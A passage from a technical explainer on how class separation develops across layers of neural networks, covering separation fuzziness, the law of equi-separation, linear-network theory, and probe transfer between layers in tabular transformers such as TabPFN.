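In GPT-2, the first component held 97% of the variance, so PCA set to retain 95% of the variance would keep only that component. Most of this variance came from the first token in each sequence, and the share fell to 4% when Delisle and Tan excluded that token. Excluding it also lowered the share in Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it stayed at 99.7%. In one version of the image transformer DINOv2, the first component also held 96% of the variance, compared with only 4% in a version with extra tokens for storing intermediate results.

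Outlier dimensions can also make a pooled PCA unsuitable for some layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the variance from then on, which also affects probe transfer. A pooled PCA would weight those two dimensions heavily even in the layers before they appear. With them removed, the pattern of variation still drifted smoothly with depth, so the best directions for one layer may not suit a distant one.

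None of this shows that tabular models have outlier dimensions. In GPT-2, outlier dimensions depend on a special first position, whereas tabular models treat the rows as an unordered set. Normalising the running total would not rule them out, because it fixes a vector's length but not how it is divided among the coordinates. Reporting the first component's share of the variance at each layer would settle the question with little computation.

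### Comparing the remedies

Fitting a separate PCA to each layer subtracts that layer's own mean and stops long vectors in one layer from determining what PCA keeps in another. But each layer then has its own directions, and perhaps a different number of them, so distances are harder to compare across depth. PCA could also still discard everything except a strong outlier dimension in a layer that has one, as in GPT-2. A compromise is to subtract each layer's own mean, rescale each layer to the same total variance, and then fit one PCA to all of them. All layers then share one space and have equal weight, but a direction that only one layer uses can still fall below the threshold.

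Standardising subtracts the mean of each coordinate and divides by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this made cosine similarity agree better with human judgements of word similarity. It also removed an apparent decline in the quality of the later layers, which suggests that outlier dimensions can create a false trend across depth. However, standardising gives a coordinate of pure noise as much weight as an informative one. Because it treats each coordinate separately, it also cannot fully correct a dominant direction spread over many coordinates.

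Whitening rotates the data onto their principal components and rescales each component to the same variance. In the borrower example, repayment would then count as much as loan size. But whitening also amplifies weak noise directions and can bring back the concentration that PCA was supposed to reduce.

Whitening needs many more rows than coordinates. If there are no more rows than coordinates and no row is a weighted average of the others, full whitening makes all pairs of rows equally far apart, so the gap is exactly zero whatever the classes. TabPFN v2 has 192 coordinates, and many of the study's smaller tables have fewer rows than that, so whitening each of those tables separately would be useless.

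The benefit also varies between models. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a representation from a small number of features, with and without whitening. Whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39% in Qwen-2.5-7B, made little difference in GPT-2 and slightly increased the error in Gemma-2-2B. They measured reconstruction, not class distances, so this is only indirect evidence about the separation gap.

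Reporting the gap at several variance thresholds, such as 80%, 95%, 99% and 100%, shows whether the choice of threshold matters, although it does not correct anything. In the example of the borrowers, the gap is zero at 95% and reappears at 100%. The 100% curve still subtracts the mean, so comparing it with raw distances shows the effect of that subtraction alone. Running the same thresholds on a pooled fit and on separate fits for each layer would show whether the pooled fit had discarded class differences in the early layers in favour of variance in the later ones.

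## Ratios of spread to separation in image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers usually measure separation with a ratio, the spread within classes divided by the separation between them, instead of a difference like the separation gap. He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, computed such a ratio after every layer of trained networks and found that separation was progressive, with each layer reducing the ratio by roughly the same factor.

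### Separation fuzziness

He and Su call their ratio separation fuzziness and define it as:

D = Tr(SSw SSb⁺)

- SSw is a matrix (a square table of numbers) that describes the spread within classes. It contains the variances and covariances of the examples around their own class means.
- SSb describes the spread between classes in the same way. It contains the variances and covariances of the class means around the overall mean, with larger classes counting for more.
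- SSb⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of SSb. Dividing by a matrix means multiplying by its inverse, but SSb usually has no ordinary inverse, because the means of K classes differ in at most K − 1 directions. The pseudo-inverse inverts SSb in those directions and is zero in all others.
- Tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

So D takes each direction in which the class means differ, divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, and adds up the results. A low D means well-separated classes. For two classes of equal size, with v as the within-class variance along the line through the two means, the formula reduces to:

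D = 4v / ‖μA − μB‖²

The table uses an example of eight borrowers, each represented by two numbers. The first number is 1 or 3 for those who repaid and 7 or 9 for those who defaulted. The second is −2 or 2 and is unrelated to repayment, and each class contains all four combinations of its values. The table shows the borrowers before a layer and after each of three alternative layers. It also includes a simpler measure, the trace ratio Tr(SSw)/Tr(SSb), which several later studies use.

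| | Before | Layer halves the spread of each class in the first number | Layer removes all variation in the second number | Layer triples both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class variances | 1 and 4 | 0.25 and 4 | 1 and 0 | 9 and 36 |
| Between-class variances | 9 and 0 | 9 and 0 | 9 and 0 | 81 and 0 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Trace ratio | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Gap in squared distances | 36 | 36 | 36 | 324 |

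Unlike the gap, D changes when the classes tighten in the first number and stays the same when both numbers are tripled. The layer that removes all variation in the second number changes the trace ratio but not D, because D measures spread only along the line between the class means, while the trace ratio includes spread in every direction.

D also stays the same if a layer rotates all the representations or adds the same vector to each, but other linear changes can alter it. If a layer adds each borrower's first number to the second, D doubles from 0.11 to 0.22, because the line between the means now runs through some of the irrelevant variation. A later layer could undo this and bring D back to 0.11. A linear probe could classify the borrowers equally well throughout, so D, too, can improve without any enrichment.

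### The law of equi-separation

He and Su trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer. The networks had 4, 8 or 20 layers and learned to classify Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. With three training algorithms, this gave nine networks. In all nine, the logarithm of D fell in almost a straight line with depth, and the correlation between log D and the layer number lay between −0.997 and −1.000. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that D shrinks by a constant factor ρ:

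D after layer l ≈ ρˡ × D of the raw input

He and Su call this the law of equi-separation. In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every 3.5 layers. At that rate, 19 steps from one layer to the next reduce D to 2.2% of its original value.

These correlations are a less demanding test than they seem, because any curve that falls fairly steadily correlates strongly with depth. Even if the layers of a 20-layer network alternately lowered log D by 0.1 and 0.3, the correlation would be −0.999. He and Su treat a correlation of −0.971 as a much less clear case. They obtained it by training the first ten layers of a network while the last ten stayed fixed, and then the reverse. That network classified 19.7% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 23.9% for one trained in the normal way. Both scores are low partly because the networks were trained on only 1,000 tiny images.

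The law's ρ depends on the network's depth, so adding layers does not always lower the final D. On Fashion-MNIST, the 20-layer networks ended with a higher D than the 8-layer ones. The final D was lowest with 6 layers on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 10 on Fashion-MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10, which matches the usual ranking of these datasets by difficulty. These depths best separate the training images but may not be best for classifying new ones.

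He and Su also suggest why equal progress might be useful. The total reduction in D is the product of the reductions at each layer. If a disturbance adds the same small amount ε to every layer's factor, the product changes least when all the factors are equal. For example, two layers with factors of 0.5 and 0.5 reduce D to a quarter, as do two layers with factors of 0.25 and 1. The disturbance changes the product by about ε in the first case and 1.25ε in the second. He and Su acknowledge that real disturbances are unlikely to be equal across layers. This benefit of equal factors also does not explain why training would produce them.

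### When the law holds

The law holds for the training images late in training, once the network classifies them almost perfectly. Before training, D may rise with depth. Early in training, the first layers improve faster than the last ones, which catch up later. In a 20-layer network, the straight line appeared after about 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

He and Su's standard set-up makes a good fit to the law more likely. For each network, they tried five or seven learning rates (the size of each change to the weights) and kept the one whose results best matched the law. They also used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a group of examples. Without it, deep networks were hard to train, and the law was often unclear even when training succeeded. Most experiments used 1,000 images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The law still held when they changed the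 image size, sample size or class balance, although D fell more slowly when some classes had five times as many examples as others.

In residual networks, the law fails from layer to layer but holds when each block counts as one step. A block is a group of two or three layers whose combined output the network adds to a running total. This makes sense because the running total changes only at the end of a block. The law was less clear in ResNet18, a deeper residual network. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed it only with a suitable balance of depth, filter size and other settings.

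The law is clearest in plain fully connected networks, where each layer replaces its input. Equal progress in separation therefore does not require layers to add to a shared running total, so finding it in a residual network would not show that the network refines a shared estimate.

### What theory has proved

The proofs so far concern deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training still spreads the computation across the layers. In *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved that each layer multiplies the trace ratio by at most 2(√K + 1)ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the scale of the weights before training.

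The theorem requires as many input dimensions as examples, examples at right angles to each other, classes of equal size, and a network that fits the labels exactly. The weights must also start as small multiples of rotations and remain balanced, which roughly means that neighbouring layers stretch their inputs equally. For five classes, the limit is about 6.5ε², so the theorem guarantees a reduction only if ε is below 0.39. Yaras and colleagues used ε = 0.5 in their experiments on separation, which gives a limit of about 1.6 and therefore no guaranteed reduction. The ratio still fell steadily, including in networks with nonlinear layers.

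Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, relaxed some of these conditions and proved a lower limit as well as an upper one. Their examples need only be nearly perpendicular, and there can be more dimensions than examples. They assume that the trained network has the smallest weights that fit the data, and that those weights are balanced and close to low-rank. They could prove these properties only for a narrower case like that of Yaras and colleagues, but the properties held approximately in their wider experiments.

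The reason for the constant factor is fairly simple:

1. Training changes each weight matrix only in a few directions, which are tied to the labels. In all other directions, the matrix keeps multiplying its input by about ε.
2. The differences between examples of the same class lie in these other directions, so their variance shrinks by ε² at each layer.
3. The network has to map n perpendicular examples of a class to the same label, which requires stretching the direction of the class mean by √n overall.
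4. Balanced layers share this stretching equally, so in a network of L layers, each increases the variance between classes by a factor of n^(1/L).
5. Each layer therefore multiplies the trace ratio by about ε²/n^(1/L).

With ten examples per class, six layers and ε = 0.3, this factor is about 0.06. He and Su's 20-layer network had a factor of 0.818 for a different ratio, so the theory reproduces the straight line but is of little use for predicting its slope in real networks.

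If the examples are exactly perpendicular to each other and equally long, the difference between an example and its class mean is perpendicular to every class mean. D is then zero before the first layer, so only the trace ratio can fall. These proofs therefore explain a similar law for the trace ratio, but not He and Su's law for D. He and Su argue that nonlinearity is essential because linear maps leave D roughly unchanged.

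Linear layers also make it easy to tell separation from enrichment. Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with three nonlinear layers followed by five linear ones. Probes fitted the training labels almost perfectly after the first few layers, and the linear layers then kept tightening the classes, much as nonlinear layers did in a comparison network. A linear layer cannot make a class newly readable to a linear probe, because the layer and a linear probe on its output together amount to a linear probe on its input. The ratio therefore kept falling across layers that could not have added any linearly readable information. Wang and colleagues conclude that each layer plays an equally important role in learning features, but their evidence supports this only for compression.

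Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derived a constant factor by calculating the most probable representations, given the data and a starting distribution for the weights, rather than by following training step by step. In a network with N units per layer, each layer multiplies the trace ratio by roughly 1 − r/N, where r depends mainly on the data. Over L layers, the ratio falls to about e^(−rL/N) of its initial value, so a network twice as wide needs about twice as many layers for the same reduction.

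This derivation assumes that all pairs of examples from the same class are equally similar, and likewise all pairs from different classes. Real data do not have this symmetry. Even in an experiment with four artificial classes, the trained networks separated the classes more slowly than predicted in the first layers before settling at the predicted rate.

### Why some layers separate more than others

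In many trained networks, some layers contribute more to class separation than others. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (Shi, Pan and Dokmanić, 2024) plots the logarithm of the trace ratio against depth while varying the network's nonlinearity and the noise in training. The network's units leave positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by a slope between 0 and 1, where 1 gives a linear network and 0 the most nonlinear one. The experiments increase noise by corrupting the data and labels, raising the learning rate, randomly switching off more units (dropout), or basing each weight update on fewer examples.

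With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the last layers did most of the separation. More noise evened out the layers' contributions, and with still more, the first layers did most of the separation. All four sources of noise had this effect. He and Su's straight line is thus one case in a continuous range. Since the learning rate changes where a network falls in that range, their practice of choosing the learning rate with the best fit makes a straight line much easier to find.

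Shi and colleagues explain the pattern with a mechanical analogy. A row of blocks on a table is joined by springs, with one end fixed and a hand pulling the other. Each spring represents a layer, and its stretch represents the separation that the layer achieves. The springs would stretch equally without friction, but friction on each block offsets part of the pull, so springs closer to the hand stretch more. If μ is the friction on each block and k is the stiffness of each spring, each spring stretches by μ/k more than the one before it. For example, four springs with a total stretch of 10 and μ/k = 1 stretch by 1, 2, 3 and 4.

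Friction represents nonlinearity, which weakens the training signal on its way back to the first layers. Shaking the table represents noise and helps the blocks slide. If friction is the same in both directions, strong shaking makes the stretches equal again. To reproduce networks in which the first layers do most of the separating, Shi and colleagues had to assume more friction against movement away from the hand. With twice as much friction in that direction, strong shaking changes the stretches in the example to 3.25, 2.75, 2.25 and 1.75. They justify the assumption by pointing out that noise builds up as a signal passes forward through a network, so the deepest layers have the noisiest updates.

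The model reproduces the whole range of curves with few assumptions, but it is still an analogy. Shi and colleagues did not derive friction from a network's equations, and they chose the difference between the two directions partly because it gives the right pattern.

They also found that networks whose layers separated the classes most evenly tended to classify new images best. In one set of MNIST runs, test accuracy was 91.9% when the last layers did most of the separation, 92.5% when it was even across layers, and 90.0% when the first layers did most of it. Each figure comes from a single run, and the first two differ by only 0.6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, networks whose last layers did slightly more of the separation performed best when the learning rate was the source of noise. In a convolutional network that relied on its last layers, 5% dropout made separation more even and improved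 accuracy, while 30% shifted it too far toward the first layers and reduced accuracy. Dropout can improve accuracy for other reasons, so this does not show that even separation caused the gain.

### The generalized discrimination value

An earlier measure, the generalized discrimination value (GDV), combines features of the gap and the ratios. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, first standardise each coordinate, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ½. They then calculate:

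GDV = (average distance within classes − average distance between classes) / √m

Here m is the number of coordinates, and dividing by its square root makes layers of different widths comparable. The GDV is a separation gap with the sign reversed, computed on standardised data. It is about 0 if the labels are random and −1 if two equally large classes have each shrunk to a point. It is −0.63 for the four borrowers at 1, 3, 7 and 9, and falls to −0.82 when they move to 1.5, 2.5, 7.5 and 8.5. Schilling and colleagues average the within-class distance over classes, so a large class cannot dominate the average.

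Schilling and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 15 layers and computed the GDV on test images. On MNIST, the GDV fell from the first layer. It began to fall quickly only after two layers on Fashion-MNIST and after five on CIFAR-10, and until then it stayed flat or rose. The fast fall lasted about five layers on every dataset, and then the GDV levelled off or fell slowly. They suggest that difficult images first need preparatory steps, which may temporarily mix the classes.

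The GDV can start flat even if the law of equi-separation holds. For two classes of equal size and a single coordinate, a version of the GDV based on squared distances equals −1/(1 + D). The table shows the absolute value of this version when D falls by a factor of four at every layer.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
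| Standardised gap, 1/(1 + D) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Every layer reduces D by the same proportion, but the gap is nearly flat at first, then rises quickly and levels off. A sudden jump in a measure based on differences is therefore weak evidence that one layer contributed most of the progress. A decrease in the gap is harder to reconcile with the law, because in this simple case the gap cannot shrink while D falls.

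Schilling and colleagues passed photographs from Caltech-101, a collection with about a hundred classes, through ResNet50, a residual network trained on another collection with other classes. The GDV never entered a fast phase of decline across the network's main layers and dropped sharply only in the second-last layer. Because the network had not learned to distinguish the Caltech-101 classes, the flat curve does not show how it separates the classes it was trained on.

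Another of their experiments shows that separation can grow without labels. They trained a deep belief network on MNIST one layer at a time, with each layer learning only to model the patterns in its input. The GDV still fell for about 30 layers before rising again. Images of the same digit resemble each other, so a network that captures these resemblances can separate the classes without making or refining any prediction about them.

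### How separation changes during training

Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalization*, found that separation does not keep growing for as long as the network improves, so it does not simply reflect progress on the task. They trained a small network with 20 hidden units on 8,192 MNIST images in two classes. After each epoch, they scaled every hidden representation to length 1 and measured the radius of each class and the distance between the two class centres.

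For roughly the first 12 to 15 epochs, the classes shrank and moved apart. They then slowly expanded and moved closer together, but ended up better separated than at the start. The training error fell throughout. This reversal came at nearly the same training error regardless of the initial weights, the training algorithm or the sample of images. Ciceri and colleagues found similar reversals on other image collections, including in an 8-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

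They traced the reversal to about 800 images that the network still misclassified when it began, which they call stragglers. When they retrained the network without the stragglers, the classes tightened without reversing. Removing the same number of random images had little effect. The network probably separates the large majority of easy images first, then gives up some of that separation to classify the difficult ones correctly.

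Leaving the stragglers out of training raised the test error far more than leaving out random images, except on test images with heavy noise, where leaving out the stragglers could help. The more widely separated representation was therefore not the better one. These results concern changes within a layer during training, so they do not contradict a steady fall in D from layer to layer at the end of training. But they show that a network can improve its predictions while its classes become less separated.

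*The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports a related pattern in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Linear probes showed that the early blocks became better at separating the classes during training and then lost some of that ability, while the later blocks kept improving. This happened with 4, 8 and 12 blocks on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10, and with 12 blocks on another dataset. ResNet50 showed no such loss. In this transformer, training seems to have moved class separation towards the later blocks, which fits poorly with the idea that every layer should separate the classes as well as it can.

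### Newer architectures and held-out data

He and Su found that a looser version of the law, which they call fuzzy, holds on test images. Shi and colleagues found that curves for training and test images had similar shapes, whether most of the separation happened in the first layers or the last. In the networks that Schilling and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the classes were better separated in the training images than in the test images at every layer. Part of the separation in training data therefore comes from fitting those particular images.

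Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, confirmed the general fall in wide networks, with six hidden layers of 4,096 units, trained on four image datasets. Once training had begun, D divided by the number of classes fell with depth on the training images. In the last hidden layer on CIFAR-10, it dropped from 21.3 before training to 0.034 at the end. But a continuous fall with depth is a weaker result than a fall by the same factor at every layer.

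In the same networks, classes can tighten by one measure and become more variable by another. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split each class into two random halves, summarised the correlations between every pair of units' activations in each half, and compared the summaries. In the last hidden layer on CIFAR-10, the difference between the halves grew about 60-fold during training, even as the examples drew closer to their class mean. Correlations don't depend on the size of the variation, so they can change greatly even when little variation is left. Units that never responded to a given class, between 24% and 56% of the layer, explained some but not all of the effect.

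The evidence for transformers is thin. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that a small vision transformer trained on MNIST reached a within-to-between ratio of 0.015 to 0.021 at its last layer. This shows that a transformer can end with tightly clustered classes, but not how the clustering develops across layers. He and Su's law failed in the language model BERT, which they trained further to recognise positive and negative sentences. They suggest that this is because the layers of a language model build features for individual pieces of text, while the classes belong to whole sentences. Tabular transformers lack that mismatch, since their classes belong to whole rows. Gong and colleagues measured a similar ratio in tabular transformers and found that it improved at different depths in different models, which supports progressive separation as a trend but not the equal steps of He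 and Su's law.

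## Testing a probe on layers it was not trained on

A probe relies on particular directions in one layer's representation, and researchers can test whether those directions still separate the classes at other layers. This helps show whether a later layer keeps the features found in an earlier one. Distances and ratios cannot show this, because they describe only how each layer arranges the classes.

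### One probe per layer

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) kept a network's weights fixed and trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on every layer. Each probe multiplies the layer's representation by a matrix, adds a constant for each class, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training a probe cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, so the result depends more on the layer than on luck in training.

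They applied the method to ResNet50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of new images that each probe misclassified.

| Block | Input | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 3 | 256 | 512 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Probe error | 99% | 94% | 87% | 76% | 77% | 67% | 51% | 41% | 31% |

The probes' error rose only once across all 16 blocks, between blocks 7 and 8. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole image to keep the probes small, so the probes on the last blocks had eight times as many channels as the probe on the first, which may explain some of the improvement. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% between blocks 8 and 13, which have the same number of channels.

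The error falls with depth because a linear classifier can extract the class more easily from later blocks, not because those blocks contain more information about it. Each block computes its output from the previous block's output alone, so it cannot add information about the class that the previous output lacks.

Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. In the middle layers, separability "happens only as a by-product". The training objective also doesn't require a middle layer to store a feature in the same way as the layer before it.

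Later work has found that performance does not always rise with depth. *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* tested two models of gene activity in cells. For reconstructing how cells develop, the best layer was 60% of the way through the network and did 31% better than the final layers. For predicting how resting immune cells respond to a perturbation, the first layer was best. Biologists use the models' representations for both tasks, but the models were pretrained on a different task, so training did not directly optimize the last layer for either.

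### Why native probes cannot show that a feature keeps its form

A native probe is one tested on the layer it was trained on. Because each layer gets its own probe, native scores can stay high even if the network stores the class differently at every layer. Suppose layer 1 puts the two classes at 1 and −1 in the first coordinate. Layer 2 moves this difference to the second coordinate and fills the first with noise, and layer 3 moves it back to the first with the signs reversed. Native probes have an AUC of 1 at all three layers. The probe from layer 1 has an AUC of 0.5 on layer 2 and 0 on layer 3, where it ranks every pair of examples from opposite classes in the wrong order.

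TabPFN v2 is a less extreme case. In *Early Stopping Tabular In-Context Learning*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2025) gave each layer its own decoder, a small network that turns a representation into a prediction. They trained each decoder on about 820,000 artificial tables, with the rest of the model fixed, then tested it on the 34 tables of PMLBmini. By layer 5, these decoders matched the full model's average AUC of 0.886. The model's original decoder, trained to read the last layer, did much worse on the middle layers. Those layers contained the information, but in a form the original decoder could not use well.

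A transfer matrix records this comparison for every pair of layers. The entry in row i and column j is the score of a probe trained on layer i and tested on layer j. The diagonal holds the native scores. Entries above it show transfer from earlier to later layers, and entries below it show the reverse. If all layers store the class in the same way, a probe should work about as well on another layer as on its own. A low entry can mean that the test layer lacks a feature or stores it in another form, or that the probe never learned anything useful, so interpreting it requires the native scores of both layers.

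In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), probes for the state of a digit puzzle failed on all later layers if they were trained on layers 1 to 3, but those trained on layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly across the middle of the network. The paper concludes that the representation is absent before layer 4. Transfer could also fail because the first layers hold the same content in another form. Telling these explanations apart requires the scores of the layer 1 to 3 probes on the layers they were trained on.

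Language models show no consistent asymmetry between moving a probe to later layers and moving it to earlier ones. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes for a model's preferences transferred well within the middle and late layers but poorly between early and late layers, in both directions. Belrose and colleagues did find an asymmetry in Pythia 12B. Moving a probe to a nearby layer usually increased its loss only modestly, but training late and testing early increased it more than the reverse, which they link to the model's outlier dimensions and not to added features. Finding such a difference requires testing both directions. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) trained a single probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on layers 0 to 19, so it has no early-to-late score for comparison.

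### The protocol for tabular models

A probe needs labelled rows for training, and a tabular model normally receives all the labelled rows as its support set. Balef and colleagues therefore split the original training rows in two:

1. Half of the training rows form the support set, which the model receives with their labels.
2. The other half join the query set. The model receives them without labels, although the researchers know the labels.
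3. The model processes the whole table once, and the researchers record the representation of every query row after each layer.
4. They train a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on one layer's representations of the query rows from step 2.
5. They score it on the remaining query rows, the original test rows, at that layer and at every other layer.

The diabetes table, for example, has 768 rows, so three-fold cross-validation gives 512 training rows and 256 test rows in each fold. Half of the training rows (256) are the model's support rows, and the other 256 train the probe. The 256 test rows are used for scoring.

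The researchers train and test the probe only on query rows because support rows carry their labels. Suppose a support row's representation holds its label in one coordinate and a useful but noisy feature in another. A probe trained on support rows could use the label coordinate alone and classify every support row correctly, at the first layer as well as the last. Transfer would then look excellent in both directions even if the network had done no inference. On query rows, where the label coordinate is blank, the same probe would do no better than chance.

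This precaution may explain why two studies of TabPFN v2 disagree. Biloš and colleagues trained probes on support rows and found accuracy near chance until layer 8. Küken and colleagues trained decoders to predict unlabelled rows, and these performed well by layer 5. The studies also used different decoders and tables, so the choice of rows is only one possible reason.

The split leaves the model with half its usual labelled rows, so the results come from a harder task than normal use. On the smallest table, only about 14 rows are left to train the probe, far too few to determine a weight for each of TabPFN v2's 192 coordinates. With two positive and two negative test rows, the AUC can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, unless some scores are tied.

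### What the normalised AUC could be

Balef and colleagues report a "normalized AUC" but do not define the normalisation. Two conventions are common in research on tabular models. The technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) rescales scores for each table and fold so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. The benchmark paper *TabArena* (2025) assigns 1 to the best method on each table and 0 to the median method and any method below it.

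Both conventions compare models, so applying them to probes requires deciding which scores to rescale together. For example, a two-layer network might have a native AUC of 0.76 at layer 1 and 0.84 at layer 2, with an AUC of 0.76 for early-to-late transfer and 0.69 for late-to-early transfer.

| Rescaling | Early-to-late | Late-to-early |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Worst of the four scores 0, best 1 | about 0.5 | 0 |
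| Median of the four scores 0, best 1, lower scores raised to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst 0, best 1, separately for each test layer | 0 | 0 |

The first convention makes a difference of 0.07 look like half the scale, and the other two remove it. Rescaling each table separately also gives as much weight to a table where all probes score between 0.88 and 0.90 as to one where they range from 0.5 to 0.9. The published matrices can therefore support a claim about direction, but readers can learn little about the size of the effect from their colours.

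Normalisation is unlikely to have created the asymmetry. An earlier workshop paper, *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2025), used the same protocol but reported the plain average AUC, and found an asymmetry in the same direction.

### Results in tabular models

In all six models of the 2026 study, early-to-late transfer generally worked better than late-to-early transfer. Balef and colleagues call the pattern consistent but dependent on the model. They repeated the test with three other probes and mention no exception:

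- **k-nearest neighbours** gives a row the most common class among the training rows closest to it. In a transfer test, the row comes from one layer and its neighbours from another, so the result depends directly on distances between layers.
- **Linear discriminant analysis** draws a flat boundary based on the class means and the spread around them.
- **The model's own decoder**, trained further on one layer's representations, can also use nonlinear patterns.

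The four probes agree, so the pattern probably doesn't come from a quirk of logistic regression. But they all use representations from the same models and tables, so their results are not independent.

The asymmetry also appeared on the six TabArena tables with more than two classes. The score there was a normalised form of balanced accuracy, which is the share of rows classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. Adding the same amount to all of a probe's scores can move many rows across the boundary between two classes, which can change balanced accuracy. It does not change the AUC, which depends only on how the rows are ranked. Some of the multiclass asymmetry could therefore reflect misplaced boundaries.

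For regression, Balef and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Typical errors were again smaller when the probe was transferred from early to late layers than in the reverse direction. A random forest usually splits the data at fixed values of single coordinates, so it is sensitive to shifts in those coordinates as well as to missing features. The result extends the pattern to regression, but it does not repeat the linear test.

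In the workshop paper, Balef and colleagues describe the differences between models in more detail, using three models and the 15 binary TabArena tables. The asymmetry was strongest in TabPFN v2, noticeable only in the early layers of TabPFN v1, and weakest in TabICL. They used a single fold, repetition and set of model weights, so small differences may not be stable. They also found that probes from different middle layers could often replace one another, which they took as a sign that those layers share a representation space.

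### A model with one added feature

Balef and colleagues suppose that added features produce the asymmetry, and a small mathematical model shows how they could. Layer 1 carries a feature a, and layer 2 carries a and a second feature b. For each feature, the class averages differ by 1 and the values within each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. The noise in the two features is independent. At layer 1, the coordinate that will later hold b contains only noise, with the same standard deviation.

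If d is the signal-to-noise ratio of a probe's score, then:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two examples, and both contribute noise. The best linear probe at layer 1 uses only a. At layer 2, the two features are equally informative, so the best probe adds them with equal weight.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Score | Difference between class averages | Standard deviation | AUC |
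|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Layer 1 | a | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | a | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Layer 2 | Layer 2 | a + b | 2 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| Layer 2 | Layer 1 | a + noise | 1 | 1.41 | 0.69 |

The early probe scores 0.76 on both layers, so layer 2 still carries a in the same coordinate with the same sign. The native score rises from 0.76 on layer 1 to 0.84 on layer 2, so a linear probe can read something from layer 2 that it could not read from layer 1. The late probe scores 0.69 on layer 1, below the native 0.76, because half of its weight falls on a coordinate that does not yet carry b.

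Other changes between the layers would give different scores:

| Change at layer 2 | Native, layer 1 | Native, layer 2 | Early-to-late | Late-to-early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a and adds b | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Keeps a and adds nothing | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Replaces a with noise and adds b | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reverses the sign of a and adds b | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

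Cumulative enrichment is the only one of these four cases in which an early probe keeps its score on later layers while a late probe loses some of its score on earlier ones. This pattern therefore supports the cumulative enrichment interpretation, although other changes, such as a different level of noise at each layer, can also produce an asymmetry.

A layer cannot create information about the class, so if it "adds" the feature b, b must already be present at layer 1 in a form that a linear probe cannot read, for example as the product of two coordinates. In models with a vector for every cell, b could also come from another cell of the same row. Balef and colleagues treat the probe's score as an approximation of the information a layer holds about the label, but the score measures only the part that the probe can use.

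#### The missing feature is not enough

The late-to-early score of 0.69 depends on the noise in b's coordinate at layer 1. If that coordinate were constant, the late probe would add the same number to every row's score, so the ranking would depend only on a. The AUC would then be 0.76, the same as the early-to-late score.

| Standard deviation in b's coordinate at layer 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
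| Late-to-early AUC | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

In all five cases, layer 2 keeps a and adds the same b, with native scores of 0.76 and 0.84. The size of the asymmetry therefore does not measure how much a layer adds. A network can add information to its representation without any asymmetry in AUC, and unrelated variation in the earlier layer can cause a large asymmetry. Tabular models probably have such variation, because their representations must also describe features of the row that have little to do with its class.

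The same point corrects the example of the three-slot network from the beginning. Its unused slots contain zeros, so a late probe that gives slot one any positive weight ranks photographs after the first layer as well as an early probe does. The network would show the asymmetry in AUC only if its unused slots contained noise.

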